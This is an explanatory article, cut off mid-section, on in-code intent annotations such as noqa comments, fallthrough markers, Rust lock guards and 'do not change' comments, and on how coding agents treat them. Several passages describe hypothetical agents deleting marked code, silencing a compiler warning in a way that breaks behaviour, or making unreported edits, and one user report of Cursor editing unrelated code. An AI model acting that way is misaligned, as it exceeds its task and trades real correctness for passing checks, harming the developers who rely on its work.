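# In-code intent annotations and how reliably coding agents respect them

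## What are in-code intent annotations, and what would it mean for an agent to respect one?

An intent annotation is a marker in source code by which a programmer declares that something which looks wrong, redundant or unusual is deliberate. It may be a compiler attribute, a variable naming convention, a special comment for a checking tool, or a plain sentence such as "do not change". Programmers write these markers mostly to keep colleagues and tools from "fixing" code that works. Since 2025, coding agents have also been encountering them in large numbers. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that read files, edit them and run commands until a programming task is done.

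*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. It also found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than commits by humans alone, so reviewers have more lines to check and can more easily miss a bad deletion.

### Agents, and the tools that check code

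A harness (the software around the model that supplies its system prompt, tools and permissions) sends the model the task. The model replies, usually with tool calls, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running the tests. The harness carries out the calls, asking the user first if configured to, then adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI all work this way. Bolin (2026) describes Codex CLI as a "local software agent" in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Some users let the harness accept every action automatically, so nobody looks at an edit until the agent has finished.

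Much of what the model gets back is output from checking tools. A compiler translates a program into runnable form, rejects code that breaks the language's rules and warns about code that is legal but suspicious. A type checker verifies that values have their declared types. A linter reports code that looks suspicious or breaks coding conventions, without running it. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pylint, a linter for Python, has about 450 kinds of warning.

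Plenty of those warnings land on correct code. Hu and colleagues traced the reasons why developers had silenced or declined to fix 446 warnings. False positives, where the tool was mistaken, made up 34.4% of the reasons. In another 26.8% the developers agreed that the warning was accurate and kept the code anyway, most often because they preferred their own coding conventions. The pooled figures mix open-source Python projects with Java and JavaScript coursework by students, though, and the Python part looks rather different: 100 of its 206 reasons were deliberate decisions and only 63 were false positives. So in the open-source code, the typical silenced warning was one that a developer had understood and overruled. (The study covers human developers. It tested no agents.)

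### An import that looks unused

Pillow, a Python imaging library, accepts plugins for extra file formats. Its *Writing your own image plugin* builds one for an invented format called SPAM, then uses it with code much like the example below. The comment at the end of the import line is not in the original.

```python
from PIL import Image
import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401

with Image.open("hopper.spam") as im:
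    pass
```

The import is needed, though it looks unused because the name `SpamImagePlugin` never appears again. Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module, and the plugin file ends with two calls that register a handler for `.spam` and `.spa` files. Since version 2.1.0, Pillow has not loaded users' own plugins automatically, so users have to import them by hand.

A linter cannot detect any of this. Rule F401 in Ruff, a Python linter made by the company Astral, reports imports that the file never uses. Astral's *unused-import (F401)* gives sensible reasons for the rule, namely that such imports slow startup, risk circular imports and make code harder to read. Astral also classes deleting an unused import as a "safe" automatic fix, except in the `__init__.py` files that define a package's interface. Ruff took the rule from an older tool, Pyflakes, which parses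 source files and never imports them. Pyflakes is therefore safe to run on modules with side effects, meaning those that do something on loading beyond defining names, but it cannot detect those side effects. The comment `# noqa: F401` stops Ruff from reporting unused imports on that line.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the file. The agent searches for uses of `SpamImagePlugin`, finds none, and deletes the line along with its comment. Ruff reports no errors, and the tests pass unless one of them opens a `.spam` file. The program can no longer read the format, and the developers will probably find out only later, when a user tells them.

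This case is invented, and the closest documented ones are user reports about ordinary tools that involve no language model. Kumar's *A Rough day with Ruff --fix in Django's apps* describes Ruff's automatic fix replacing `import myapp.signals` with `pass`, which does nothing. The import connected event handlers in Django, a web framework, and carried no marker. A marker would have stopped Ruff but not necessarily other tools, because it only affects tools programmed to check for it. luabud's *Add support for ignoring unused imports diagnostics using #noqa* asked the makers of Pylance, a Python extension for code editors, to have the "Remove unused imports" command skip lines with a `#noqa` comment, which other linters already honoured.

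### Two jobs, four families

The comment in the Pillow example silences a tool. A marker can also inform a reader, but a person or an agent who reads the bare `# noqa: F401` learns only that somebody once did not want to see this warning, not why. The comment would look the same if the import registered a handler, let other files import the name from this one, or tested whether a package is installed. Astral's page discusses the last two uses. The comment would also look the same if the import were useless and somebody in a hurry had silenced the warning.

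CPython, the reference implementation of Python, has an example in its `struct` module, which imports a function called `_clearcache` and marks the line `# noqa: F401`. According to the commit message, the marker "avoids the temptation to remove an import which is used effectively". A later editor needs that information, but the file shows only the marker, so an agent would have to query the version history to find it.

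Bare markers are easy to find. sqliteimport's *Integrating with ruff*, the documentation of a small Python library, tells users to mark the library's import with exactly this comment and no explanation. *Add unexplained-noqa rule* (tjkuson, 2023) proposed a Ruff rule against unexplained `noqa` comments, and an automatic trial on existing projects flagged 546 places, 415 of them in Airflow. This count has no denominator and comes mostly from one codebase, so it doesn't give a rate for Python at large, but it shows that a big, actively maintained project can contain hundreds of unexplained `noqa` comments.

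A stated reason, meaning text attached to the marker that explains why the code is as it is, would do the second job. For example, "importing this registers the .spam handler" is enough. If a comment has that sentence but no `noqa`, it informs the reader, but Ruff can still report or delete the line.

Intent annotations fall into four families, which differ mainly in who or what reads them.

| Family | Example | Who or what acts on it |
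|---|---|---|
| Language attributes | C++'s fallthrough attribute, for a switch case that runs into the next one on purpose | The compiler, and readers who know the language |
| Naming idioms | A leading underscore on a variable that the code never uses | Linters that follow the convention, and readers who know it |
| Suppressions | `# noqa: F401` | The tools that support that comment |
| Prose comments | "Do not change: the order matters" | Readers only |

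These categories overlap. A suppression that states its reason is partly a prose comment. Naming idioms can also suppress warnings. Astral recommends marking a deliberate re-export with a "redundant" alias, which imports a thing under its own name, and one reply to luabud's request reported that putting an underscore in the import had satisfied both Pylint and Pylance. Programmers can also move the exception out of the code. Astral provides a setting that lists modules "known to have side effects on import", which F401 then ignores everywhere, but this leaves nothing on the import line for an agent to notice.

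### What counts as respect

To respect an annotation is to leave the marked behaviour and its marker in place unless the task requires a change, and to report the change when it does. Behaviour is the word that matters there. When an agent has finished with the Pillow file, what it did will match one of these descriptions:

- Code and marker both kept. The format still opens and Ruff stays quiet.
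- Marker kept, code changed. The line still carries its `# noqa: F401`, but it no longer does what it did.
- Code kept, marker removed. Nothing breaks today. The next person who runs Ruff with automatic fixes loses the import.
- Both removed, as in the story above.
- Change made or proposed, with the conflict reported. The agent deletes or rewrites the line, or asks before doing so, and tells the user that somebody had marked it as intentional.

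A changed line under an intact marker is the easiest of these to overlook, and a new Python feature makes it easy to produce. *PEP 810* (2025), a proposal accepted for Python 3.15, adds explicit lazy imports, which postpone loading a module until the program first uses it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 810?* warns that a plugin that registers itself on loading will then register only when something first reads one of its names. Nothing in the Pillow file ever reads one. An agent asked to speed up startup could write `lazy import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401`, which preserves the marker but leaves the format unregistered. Ruff might even prompt this change, since Astral's settings include one that requires lazy imports wherever they are legal, and the marker would not suppress that warning because it names only F401. Astral's sample configuration exempts modules with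 import-time side effects, but somebody has to list them. It is unclear how many imports are at risk. One participant in the forum thread on *PEP 810* insisted that such side effects are "everywhere" in real Python code and cited the trouble companies had had with an earlier, more sweeping proposal, but this is informed testimony rather than a measurement.

An agent that loses the marker while keeping the code makes a careless mistake that people also make. Hu and colleagues looked at how developers removed suppressions, and in 9 of 23 cases the suppression disappeared incidentally during a larger change with another purpose.

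A kept line does not prove that the marker had any effect, because an agent that never considered deleting the import would leave the same file. Telling the two cases apart requires a minimal pair, which is two versions of the repository that differ only in the feature being tested, here the marker. An agent can also report any change it makes, but the report appears in its messages and not in the edited file, so a count based on edits alone will not distinguish an explained deletion from a silent one.

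### Why "never touch marked code" is the wrong standard

A blanket rule would be easy to state and check, but it would also preserve many annotations that no longer do anything. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of suppressions, treats a suppression as a sign that the developer judged the warning to need no action, but that judgement can become outdated. Of the 1,873 suppressions that Hu and colleagues examined in ten open-source Python projects, 50.8% silenced no warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf. Six stale suppressions later took effect again and hid new warnings that no one had meant to hide. A change to the Java compiler, under review in October 2025 and quoted by Joelsson (2025) in *RFR*, would warn about suppressions that suppress nothing.

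Markers like the one in the Pillow example seem more likely than most to remain useful. Pylint's equivalent of F401 accounted for 35 of the suppressions that still worked. It was not among the ten most common kinds of useless suppression, which means that at most 21 of its suppressions were useless, so at least 62% were still silencing a warning.

However, whether a suppression still silences a warning is an imperfect guide to whether its purpose survives. Ninety-nine of the useless suppressions had stopped working only because Pylint renamed the warning they referred to, and the programmers' reasons for catching errors broadly may have been as good as ever. A suppression can also keep working after its purpose is gone. PyPI's *pillow-avif-plugin* describes a package that adds the AVIF image format to Pillow "until official support has been added", and that users activate with `import pillow_avif`.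 Pillow has since gained its own AVIF plugin, which appears among the built-in ones in hugovk.dev's *Speeding up Pillow's open and save*. If a project marked the old import with `# noqa: F401`, the suppression still works because the name is still unused, so no linter will report the marker as stale, even though the import has very likely outlived its purpose.

An agent is better placed than a linter to tell whether the line is needed. It can open `SpamImagePlugin.py` and find the registration calls, or run the program with and without the line and see whether a `.spam` file opens. It seems fair to expect an agent to do one of these checks before deleting the line.

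Some tasks require changing or removing the marked line. If the user asks the agent to drop SPAM support, the import has to go, along with its marker. Less obvious cases come up in ordinary maintenance. pillow-heif's *Pillow Plugin* documents two ways to add the HEIF format to Pillow: import a module that the code never refers to again, or call `register_heif_opener()`, which has an option to turn thumbnails off. If a user's code has the import, marked `# noqa: F401`, and the user asks an agent to disable HEIF thumbnails, the agent should replace the import and its marker with the function call. HEIF files will still open, and the agent should tell the user about the swap in one sentence.

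## What do fallthrough markers, unused-variable idioms and "do not change" comments actually say?

Some intent annotations give a reader more information than the bare `# noqa: F401` in the Pillow file, and some contain nothing a tool can use. Language standards, compiler manuals and source code establish what each marker means, but not whether agents leave marked code alone. Of three recent proposals for markers aimed at agents, only CodeDNA reports an experiment.

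### When a switch runs on

In C and C++, a `switch` statement jumps to the matching `case` and continues through any later cases until it reaches a `break` or another exit. Running from one case into the next is called fallthrough. Programmers sometimes use it deliberately, but it also happens when they forget a `break`. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions* points to a long list of flaws caused by missing `break` statements.

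The switch below undoes a program's setup. A program that reached stage 2 has a log to close and a buffer to free, while one that stopped at stage 1 has only the buffer to free.

```c
switch (stage) {
case 2:
    close_log();
    [[fallthrough]];
case 1:
    free_buffer();
    break;
}
```

The marker `[[fallthrough]];` is standard in C++17 and C23. According to cppreference's *C++ attribute*, a page in a widely used language reference, it has to stand on an empty statement, and the next statement to run must carry a `case` or `default` label of the same switch. The equivalent page for C, *C attribute*, includes an example with the marker after the last case, where it is an error. So the compiler does check something, though less than one might hope. GCC, the GNU project's compiler, responds like this to four possible edits when the programmer has turned on its `-Wextra` warnings:

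| Edit | GCC's response | Effect at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the marker | Warns "this statement may fall through" | None |
| Replace the marker with `break;` | Nothing | Buffer never freed |
| Delete `close_log();` and keep the marker | Nothing | Log never closed |
| Delete `case 1` and everything under it | Reports a misplaced marker | Buffer never freed |

GCC warns if someone deletes a fallthrough marker, which is harmless, but not if they replace it with `break`, which changes the behaviour, because a case that ends in `break` is ordinary code. Either restoring the marker or adding a `break` clears the warning. An agent whose goal is a clean build could therefore do either, but only restoring the marker preserves the behaviour. With the more common `-Wall` option alone, GCC doesn't give the warning at all.

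A fallthrough marker shows that somebody left out the `break` on purpose, but not why. The C++ attribute can't include a reason, so the reason has to go into a separate comment. By contrast, MrDocs, a documentation generator for C++, lists forms of `deprecated` and `nodiscard` that take a reason as a string.

In Go, unlike C, a case ends by itself, and execution continues into the next case only if the last statement is the keyword `fallthrough`. The compiler rejects the keyword in the final case of a switch and anywhere other than the end of a case. Deleting the keyword changes what the program does and produces no message, whereas deleting the C marker changes nothing at run time.

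### Comments that GCC reads

GCC also accepts a comment in place of the attribute. GCC's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* defines six levels of the `-Wimplicit-fallthrough` warning, and the level determines how strictly GCC checks the comment.

| Level | Comments that silence the warning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The warning is off |
| 1 | Any comment whatever |
| 2 | Any comment containing "fall through" or a similar spelling, in capitals or not |
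| 3 | A comment that matches one of a few patterns from start to finish |
| 4 | A few fixed spellings, such as `FALLTHROUGH` and `FALLTHRU`, with no further text |
| 5 | None; only attributes count |

At level 1, `/* TODO: add the missing break */` counts as proof that the missing `break` is intentional. Level 3 is the one that `-Wextra` turns on. Its pattern for lower-case comments is:

```text
[ \t.!]*([Ee]lse,? |[Ii]ntentional(ly)? )?fall(s | |-)?thr(ough|u)[ \t.!]*(-[^\n\r]*)?
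```

The comment may open with "else" or "intentionally", must contain "fall through" in one of several spellings, and may end with a hyphen followed by any text on the same line. A reason can only go after that hyphen. `/* fall through - the buffer outlives the log */` silences the warning, but replacing the hyphen with a colon or a long dash brings the warning back.

Experienced programmers get this wrong. A user complained that level 3 matched no comments, and Polacek (2017) replied in *-Wimplicit-fallthrough=3 doesn't seem to match any comments* that there was no bug. The user had written `// -fallthrough`, and the pattern allows no space before that hyphen. In *Clean up warnings from -Wimplicit-fallthrough*, Lane relabelled the intentional cases in PostgreSQL, a database system, because some existing comments had extra text that GCC would not accept. Lane wrote that additional text in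 the same comment is not allowed, which is slightly too strong given the hyphen rule.

Strict matching helps because a compiler that only searches for words can't distinguish a comment saying the fallthrough is intentional from one questioning it. In the mailing-list thread *Implement -Wimplicit-fallthrough (version 9)*, a GCC developer objected to accepting any text with "fall" and "through" in it, citing the comment `/* XXX Really fallthru? */` from GCC's own source. Level 2 accepts that comment as a declaration of intent, but level 3 rejects it. Other developers thought the strictness was misguided, and at least one preferred that the compiler not parse comments at all.

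Clang, the other major C compiler, recognizes no comments as fallthrough markers, so a file that uses comments GCC accepts can compile without warnings under GCC and produce a warning for each marked fallthrough under Clang. Whether Clang warns depends on its version and flags, though. Ojeda noted in *Compiler Attributes* in 2018 that Clang's version of the warning worked only for C++ and that neither `-Wall` nor `-Wextra` enabled it. Clang has since extended it to C.

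### How the Linux kernel gave up on comments

The Linux kernel had to satisfy both compilers, and its conversion is the best-documented case of a large project replacing one kind of intent annotation with another. Its style guide used to call for a `/* Fall through */` comment. *Add 'fallthrough' pseudo keyword for switch/case use* (Perches, 2019) introduced a macro, a name that the compiler replaces with other text before compiling, so that programmers could write `fallthrough;` as if it were part of the language. The macro expands to GCC's attribute from GCC 7 onwards and to a statement that does nothing on older versions.

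The kernel's rule now is that every case block must end in `break`, `fallthrough`, `continue`, `goto` or `return`. (The documentation also credits `[[fallthrough]]` to the C17 standard. That is wrong, as Ojeda had pointed out in a comment that the commit *Documentation/process* quotes.)

*treewide* (Silva, 2020) replaced the existing fallthrough comments across the kernel source tree with a macro and removed unnecessary markings. The change almost immediately broke some PowerPC boot code, which reuses files from the kernel's `lib/` directory and could not safely include the header that defines the macro, so Silva temporarily restored the comments in `lib/`. Comments work in any file because they don't need to be defined.

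Other places had no marker that Clang could read. Silva (2020), in *Fix fall-through warnings for Clang*, resolved these by adding `break`, `goto`, `return` or `fallthrough`, so somebody had to decide case by case what the code was supposed to do. Many of the decisions were easy in the fixes that the kernel merged in July 2021. Where the next case contained only `break`, adding a `break` one line earlier changed no behaviour. In a USB driver, the next case jumps to a label called `en_done`, so Silva added `fallthrough;`. A `break` there would also have silenced Clang, but the code would have skipped the jump.

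Several fixes moved a marker by one line. In the function that handles file-control requests, `fallthrough;` came just after a block that is compiled only for some machines. On other machines, the cases it belonged to were left out, but the marker remained in code that could never run. Moving it inside the block fixed this. Nobody would have noticed a misplaced comment, which is an argument for using the statement if you want to catch such errors, and for using a comment if you would rather not deal with them.

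Silva (2021), in *fallthrough fixes for Clang for 5.14-rc2*, also set GCC to level 5, under which it ignores comments as Clang does, to stop people from adding new ones. The size of the whole job is uncertain because Silva put the initial number of Clang warnings at almost 4,000 in that July message and at almost 40,000 five weeks later, in *Enable -Wimplicit-fallthrough for Clang for 5.14-rc7* (Silva, 2021).

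Some comments survived because they explain something the macro can't. In the code for PCI devices, `/* If arch decided it can't, fall through... */` is still above `fallthrough;`. The comment explains that the processor-specific code may have declined the request. Because the macro alone prevents the compiler warning, an agent that deleted the comment as a duplicate would get a clean build but lose that explanation.

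### Values that nobody uses

Compilers warn about unused variables because they are often leftovers. C and C++ have three common ways to mark one as deliberate: the standard attribute `[[maybe_unused]]`, GCC's older `unused` attribute, and the cast `(void)x;`, which evaluates the variable and throws the result away. Here is a typical use:

```c
[[maybe_unused]] int status = flush_log();
assert(status == 0);
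```

An `assert` stops the program if its condition is false, and release builds usually leave it out. The variable is therefore used in one build and unused in the other, hence the "maybe". The compiler gives no message if the marker becomes pointless, either because later code uses `status` in every build or because its last use disappears. A reader can tell from the line that `status` may be unused in some builds, but not that `flush_log()` does real work. An agent that removes both lines as dead code also stops the program from writing its log to disk.

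The cast `(void)x;` carries even less information. It often appears at the top of a function that must accept a parameter it doesn't need, because a library calls the function with a fixed list of arguments. The cast looks the same when the parameter is a leftover that the programmer should have removed.

A few of GCC's markers look like the clutter that a tidy-up removes. `calloc` takes the number of elements and then the size of each, and GCC can warn when a call seems to have them in the wrong order. If the order is intentional, GCC's suggested form is `calloc (sizeof (struct S) + 0, n)`. The `+ 0` is an intent annotation, but I doubt many readers would recognize it as one, and any edit that simplifies arithmetic will delete it.

 

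Go is stricter and its compiler rejects any file with an unused import or local variable, so a programmer who wants to keep one has to use the blank identifier, `_`. The line `import _ "image/png"` loads Go's PNG decoder only for its side effects, mainly registering the format. This is similar to the Pillow example, but the marker is more informative because the import has no usable name, so a reader knows it is there for what happens when the package loads. If somebody deletes the line, the program still builds, but decoding a PNG file fails at run time unless something else has loaded the decoder.

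The blank identifier is less informative when it discards a result. In `n, _ := strconv.Atoi(text)`, which converts text to a number, the underscore discards the error returned if the conversion fails. The programmer may have already checked the text, or may have been in a hurry.

In Python, an import that looks unused is usually a re-export, where a package's main file imports a name so that users can import it from there. A programmer can mark the re-export with the redundant alias that Astral recommends (`from .client import Client as Client`) or by listing the name in `__all__`. The list also controls what `from package import *` imports at run time, whereas the alias has no run-time effect. Type checkers treat the alias as a declaration that the name is public, but Pylint has a rule that reports such aliases as useless.

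### One underscore and a lock

Rust has the most instructive of these idioms, because two spellings that look interchangeable do different things.

```rust
static LOG_LOCK: Mutex<()> = Mutex::new(());

fn write_entry() {
    let _guard = LOG_LOCK.lock().unwrap();
    write_header();
    write_body();
}
```

A mutex is a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. Calling `lock()` waits until the lock is free and returns a value called a guard (the `unwrap()` deals with a possible error). The thread holds the lock until Rust destroys the guard, at the end of the scope of the variable that owns it. Here that is the end of the function, so the header and body of one entry stay together in the log.

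`_guard` doesn't appear again in the function, and its leading underscore keeps the compiler from warning that it's unused. Somebody tidying up might shorten the name to `_`, which many languages use for values that aren't needed. In Rust, `_` binds nothing, so the guard is destroyed at the end of that statement. This releases the lock before `write_header()` runs, and two threads can mix their entries. A participant in the forum thread *A note on Mutex Lock drop timing* admitted they had once thought the two forms behaved the same.

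Rust's *LET_UNDERSCORE_LOCK* describes a check for this mistake. The check is an error by default, so the shortened version doesn't compile. The error message, recorded in Rust's compiler tests, suggests either binding the guard to a name such as `_unused` or passing it to `drop()`, which destroys it immediately. Only the named variable restores the original behaviour. The `drop()` version compiles but keeps the bug. An agent that picks between them blindly has an even chance of choosing wrongly, though the wording "immediately dropping the value" ought to help one that reads it.

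| Code | When the lock opens | Compiler's response |
|---|---|---|
| `let _guard = m.lock().unwrap();` | End of the scope | None |
| `let _ = m.lock().unwrap();` | At once | Error |
| `drop(m.lock().unwrap());` | At once | None |
| `m.lock().unwrap();` | At once | Warning about an unused value |

This mistake matters mainly for locks like `LOG_LOCK`, which contain no data and protect something outside the mutex, such as a file. A Rust mutex usually contains the data it protects, and the program can reach that data only through the guard, so code that uses the data won't compile without a named guard.

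The error is also limited to three guard types from the standard library, which are in a fixed list in Rust's source code. Tests for Clippy, Rust's official linter, show that it covers some locks from outside the standard library, but a project has to run it. In *Using `let_underscore_lock` with my own types?*, a user asked how to extend the check to their own guards. For example, a guard might delete a temporary directory when Rust destroys it. Shortening `_dir` to `_` would then delete the directory before anything has used it, and the compiler would accept the code under the default settings.

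Rust's rule for `_` does not carry over to other languages. In C++ an underscore is an ordinary name, so `std::lock_guard _(m);` holds its lock to the end of the scope. An agent that changes the C++ line to follow the Rust rule gains nothing, while one that uses `_` the C++ way in Rust releases the lock immediately.

### Instructions in prose

A Go file produced by a program normally begins with a line such as `// Code generated by protoc-gen-go. DO NOT EDIT.` This is an English sentence with an exact definition. Tools recognize it by the following pattern, and the line has to come before the first code in the file:

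```text
^// Code generated .* DO NOT EDIT\.$
```

Leaving out the final full stop, or writing "Do not edit" instead of "DO NOT EDIT", turns Go's generated-file marker into an ordinary comment. The Go compiler ignores the line either way, but linters and editors use the marker to skip the file or to warn before an edit. The marker applies to the whole file, and a reader can infer that the generator will overwrite any manual change the next time it runs. The correct way to change such a file is to change its source and run the generator again. The pattern doesn't require the line to name the source or the command, so an agent may have to search for both.

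Outside Go, "do not edit" comments have no set wording. The header of LLVM's *Attributes in Clang* ends in "Do not edit this file by hand!!" and fits no common pattern, but it includes the command that generated the file, `clang-tblgen -gen-attr-docs`. That makes it more useful to a reader who needs to make a change than a correctly formatted line without the command.

Formatter markers also have a clear scope. A formatter rewrites a file's spacing and line breaks in a standard style. `// clang-format off` and `// clang-format on` stop ClangFormat, a C and C++ formatter, from changing the lines between them, and `# fmt: off` and `# fmt: on` do the same for Black, a Python formatter. Programmers often put these markers around a table of numbers that they have aligned by hand. The markers cover only the layout, so an agent that changes a number but keeps the columns aligned has respected them.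 They don't show whether the number was deliberate.

The free-text "do not change" comment has none of this structure. Consider an invented but ordinary example:

```python
# DO NOT CHANGE
TIMEOUT = 37
RETRIES = 3

def fetch(url):
    ...
```

The comment might cover the first constant, both constants or the rest of the file. It might forbid changing the value but allow renaming the constant, or it might forbid moving the line. It doesn't name an author to ask, though version history can sometimes supply a name and a date. It also has no expiry date, so it stays in force after the server that needed 37 seconds has gone. No tool checks any of this, so there is no warning when someone removes the comment, breaks the rule or keeps following it years after it stopped being necessary.

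A few more words would resolve most of the ambiguity in a "do not change" comment. "Keep TIMEOUT below 60, the load balancer's idle limit" identifies the value, permits some changes to it, and gives a later reader a fact to check. An agent asked to raise the timeout to 45 can do so without violating this comment, but under "do not change" it would have to stop or report a conflict.

### Vocabularies written for agents

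In the forum post *Comment-Based Code Protection in Cursor.AI*, a user reports that Cursor sometimes modifies code unrelated to the task, and asks for a comment that would put a passage off-limits "under any circumstances", such as a variable that holds the name of a language model. This is one user's report, and the user doesn't identify the model that made the edits. The request is in effect for an edit lock, which the harness would have to enforce.

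Three individual proposals use comments alone. None is a standard or reports a direct test of whether agents leave marked code in place.

*Four Comment Markers for AI-Era Codebases*, a March 2026 draft, defines four words to put at the start of a comment. `keep` means the comment must not be deleted. `why` marks a decision that looks wrong but isn't, as in `# why — ALB idle timeout is 60s, 37s leaves headroom for slow responses`. The other two link places that must agree. `ssot` ("single source of truth") marks the authoritative definition, and `sync` marks each copy.

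The definition of `keep` protects only the comment, not the code beside it, but the draft sometimes confuses the two. In one of its examples, somebody removed a CSS rule as redundant, and the draft suggests that a `keep` comment would have made the rule's purpose visible. An agent could still follow the definition by retaining the comment and deleting the rule. The vocabulary also depends on lines that the draft supplies for an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Without them, the agent has to guess the special meaning of `keep`.

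Its evidence is four incidents from 60 days of history in one codebase of about 200,000 lines. In the largest, a change to what one function returned broke 17 files and was immediately reverted. In another, a documentation conversion dropped 42 to-do items. Developers also reversed two styling clean-ups, and somebody removed a constant as dead although a planned feature needed it. The markers are meant to prevent losses like these. But the draft describes the codebase only as one with heavy AI assistance and doesn't establish that an agent made each change, and nobody reran the tasks with the markers in place.

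Voß's *@agent* proposes a single tag followed by a command, an identifier and free text. The commands include `keep`, `assumes`, `guarantees`, `sync` and the pair `enforces` and `enforced-by`. Suppose a website checks whether an email address is already taken, first in the browser and again on the server. The checks look redundant, but a user can bypass the one in the browser. Voß would mark the server's check with `@agent enforces "email-uniqueness"` and the browser's with `@agent enforced-by "email-uniqueness"`, each with a short explanation. These tags are much more specific than "do not remove" because they record which check the other one depends on.

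Voß calls the proposal an early draft and suggests a five-minute test in which you ask an agent what would break if you changed a file, add the annotations, and ask again. The test is easy to pass because the annotations contain the answer. A better second reply shows that the agent can read them, but not what it would do with the server check during a clean-up if nobody asked what would break.

CodeDNA is the most elaborate of the three. A block at the top of each Python file lists what the file provides (`exports`), which other files depend on it (`used_by`) and constraints on changing it (`rules`). Important functions contain further rules. A rule in its sample pricing module forbids discounts above a fixed maximum. The headline result on the project's page is a gain of 13 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python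 projects.

Researchers normally use SWE-bench to measure whether an agent's patch fixes the issue. CodeDNA instead measured how well agents identified the files that the real fix had changed. The agents could read, list and search files but not edit them, so this related experiment tested navigation and put no code at risk. The score was F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the identified files that were right and recall *R* is the share of the right files that the agent identified. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 60% to 72% (the page's 13 points presumably reflect rounding). The result is plausible, because a list of dependent files at the top of each file could well help an agent find its way around.

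The gain is also statistically weaker than the page claims. CodeDNA compared the two conditions on five Django tasks, with at least five runs each, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the five differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The sum was 14 out of a possible 15, and the page reports *p* = 0.040. If the annotations had no effect, all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of positive and negative differences would be equally likely. The sum is at least 14 in only two of them, when all five differences are positive or when only the smallest is negative. The exact probability is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported figure matches a normal approximation, (14 − 7.5)/√13.75 ≈ 1.75, which is unreliable with five observations.

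DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained 9 points, and CodeDNA reports *p* = 0.11 for both. The discount rule is the part of the proposal closest to an intent annotation, but it appears on the page only in an illustrative scenario. The page includes no measurement of how often an agent breaks the rule with or without the marker.

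## What does a lint suppression claim, and what does a stated reason add?

A suppression by itself tells a tool what not to report, but, like the `# noqa: F401` in the Pillow file, it doesn't tell a reader why. Here is one for Pylint:

```python
wait = config.timeout  # pylint: disable=no-member
```

Pylint raises `no-member` when it concludes that an object has no attribute of that name. The comment could have three quite different histories:

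- **The warning is false.** The program creates `timeout` while reading a settings file. Pylint never runs the program, so it can't find the attribute.
- **The code is deliberate.** The line belongs to a test, which checks that asking for an abolished setting fails with the right error.
- **Somebody postponed the repair.** A library update renamed the attribute to `read_timeout`. The line will crash when it runs, and a programmer silenced the warning to get a release out.

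An agent should leave the line alone if the warning is false or the code is deliberate. If somebody postponed the fix, the agent should use the new name and delete the comment.

Official guidance also leaves the meaning of a suppression unclear. In TypeScript, which adds type checking to JavaScript, the comment `// @ts-ignore` hides any error on the next line. Goldberg, who implemented the newer `// @ts-expect-error`, describes `@ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases where TypeScript's errors are incorrect. But Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) also suggests it when new errors appear in code with no clear owner, or when "you honestly don't have the time" to choose between the two comments. A reader who finds `@ts-ignore` therefore can't assume that the compiler was wrong.

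### How much each marker silences

A bare `# noqa` hides every Ruff warning on its line, including warnings from rules added after the comment. `# noqa: F401` hides only the unused-import warning, so an unrelated mistake on the same line still shows up. Without the colon, Ruff treats `# noqa F401` as a bare `# noqa`.

| Marker | What it silences | Where | Place for a reason | Notice when no longer needed |
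|---|---|---|---|---|
| `# noqa` | Every lint warning | Its line | A further comment | Optional in Ruff |
| `# noqa: F401` | The listed rules | Its line | A further comment | Optional in Ruff |
| `# type: ignore` | Every type error | Its line, or the whole file if at the top | A further comment | Optional in mypy |
| `# type: ignore[code]` | The listed errors | Its line | A further comment | Optional in mypy |
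| `// eslint-disable-next-line no-console -- reason` | The listed rules, or all if it lists none | The next line; other forms cover a block or file | After two or more hyphens | Warning by default |
| `// @ts-ignore` | Every type error | The next line | Free text | None |
| `// @ts-expect-error` | Every type error | The next line | Free text | Error |
| `@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")` | The named category | A whole declaration, such as a variable, method or class | A separate comment | None as of October 2025 |
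| `//nolint:errcheck // reason` | The named linters | Its line or the block it introduces | A second comment | Optional in golangci-lint |
| `#[expect(unused_variables, reason = "...")]` | The named checks | The item or statement below | The `reason` field | Warning |

Go's `nolint` is less precise than it looks. In golangci-lint, a program that runs many Go linters together, the name after the colon refers to a linter, which may perform dozens of checks. Java's `@SuppressWarnings` is also imprecise, because it attaches to a declaration. A programmer who wants to suppress a warning in one statement may have to suppress it for the whole method.

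Some suppressions affect code well beyond their own line. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) lists `# type: ignore` comments among the ways that the type `Any` enters code checked with mypy, a Python type checker. mypy permits almost any operation on an `Any` value. Suppose a file imports a function `price` from a library that has no type information, and `# type: ignore[import-untyped]` on the import line suppresses the resulting error. mypy will then accept `price("a", None)` anywhere in the file, even if the function takes a single number.

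The *Configure Rules* page for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, requires at least two hyphens before the reason in a suppression comment. With only one, ESLint reads the reason as part of the rule's name, so the original warning comes back. The page also tells programmers to document why they disabled a rule and to create a follow-up task if the suppression is temporary. Biome, another JavaScript linter, builds the reason into the syntax, as in `// biome-ignore lint/suspicious/noDebugger: reason`.

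### How a suppression expires, or fails to

A self-checking suppression raises a warning or error once the problem it silences is gone. Suppose a program uses a database library that accepts a `timeout` option but omits it from its type declarations.

```ts
// @ts-expect-error: the library's types omit "timeout"
connect({ host: "db1", timeout: 30 });
```

1. TypeScript finds an error in the call. The comment hides it and the type check passes.
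2. The library's developers add `timeout` to the declarations, so the call no longer contains an error.
3. TypeScript reports the comment itself, with the message "Unused '@ts-expect-error' directive." The type check fails until somebody deletes the comment.
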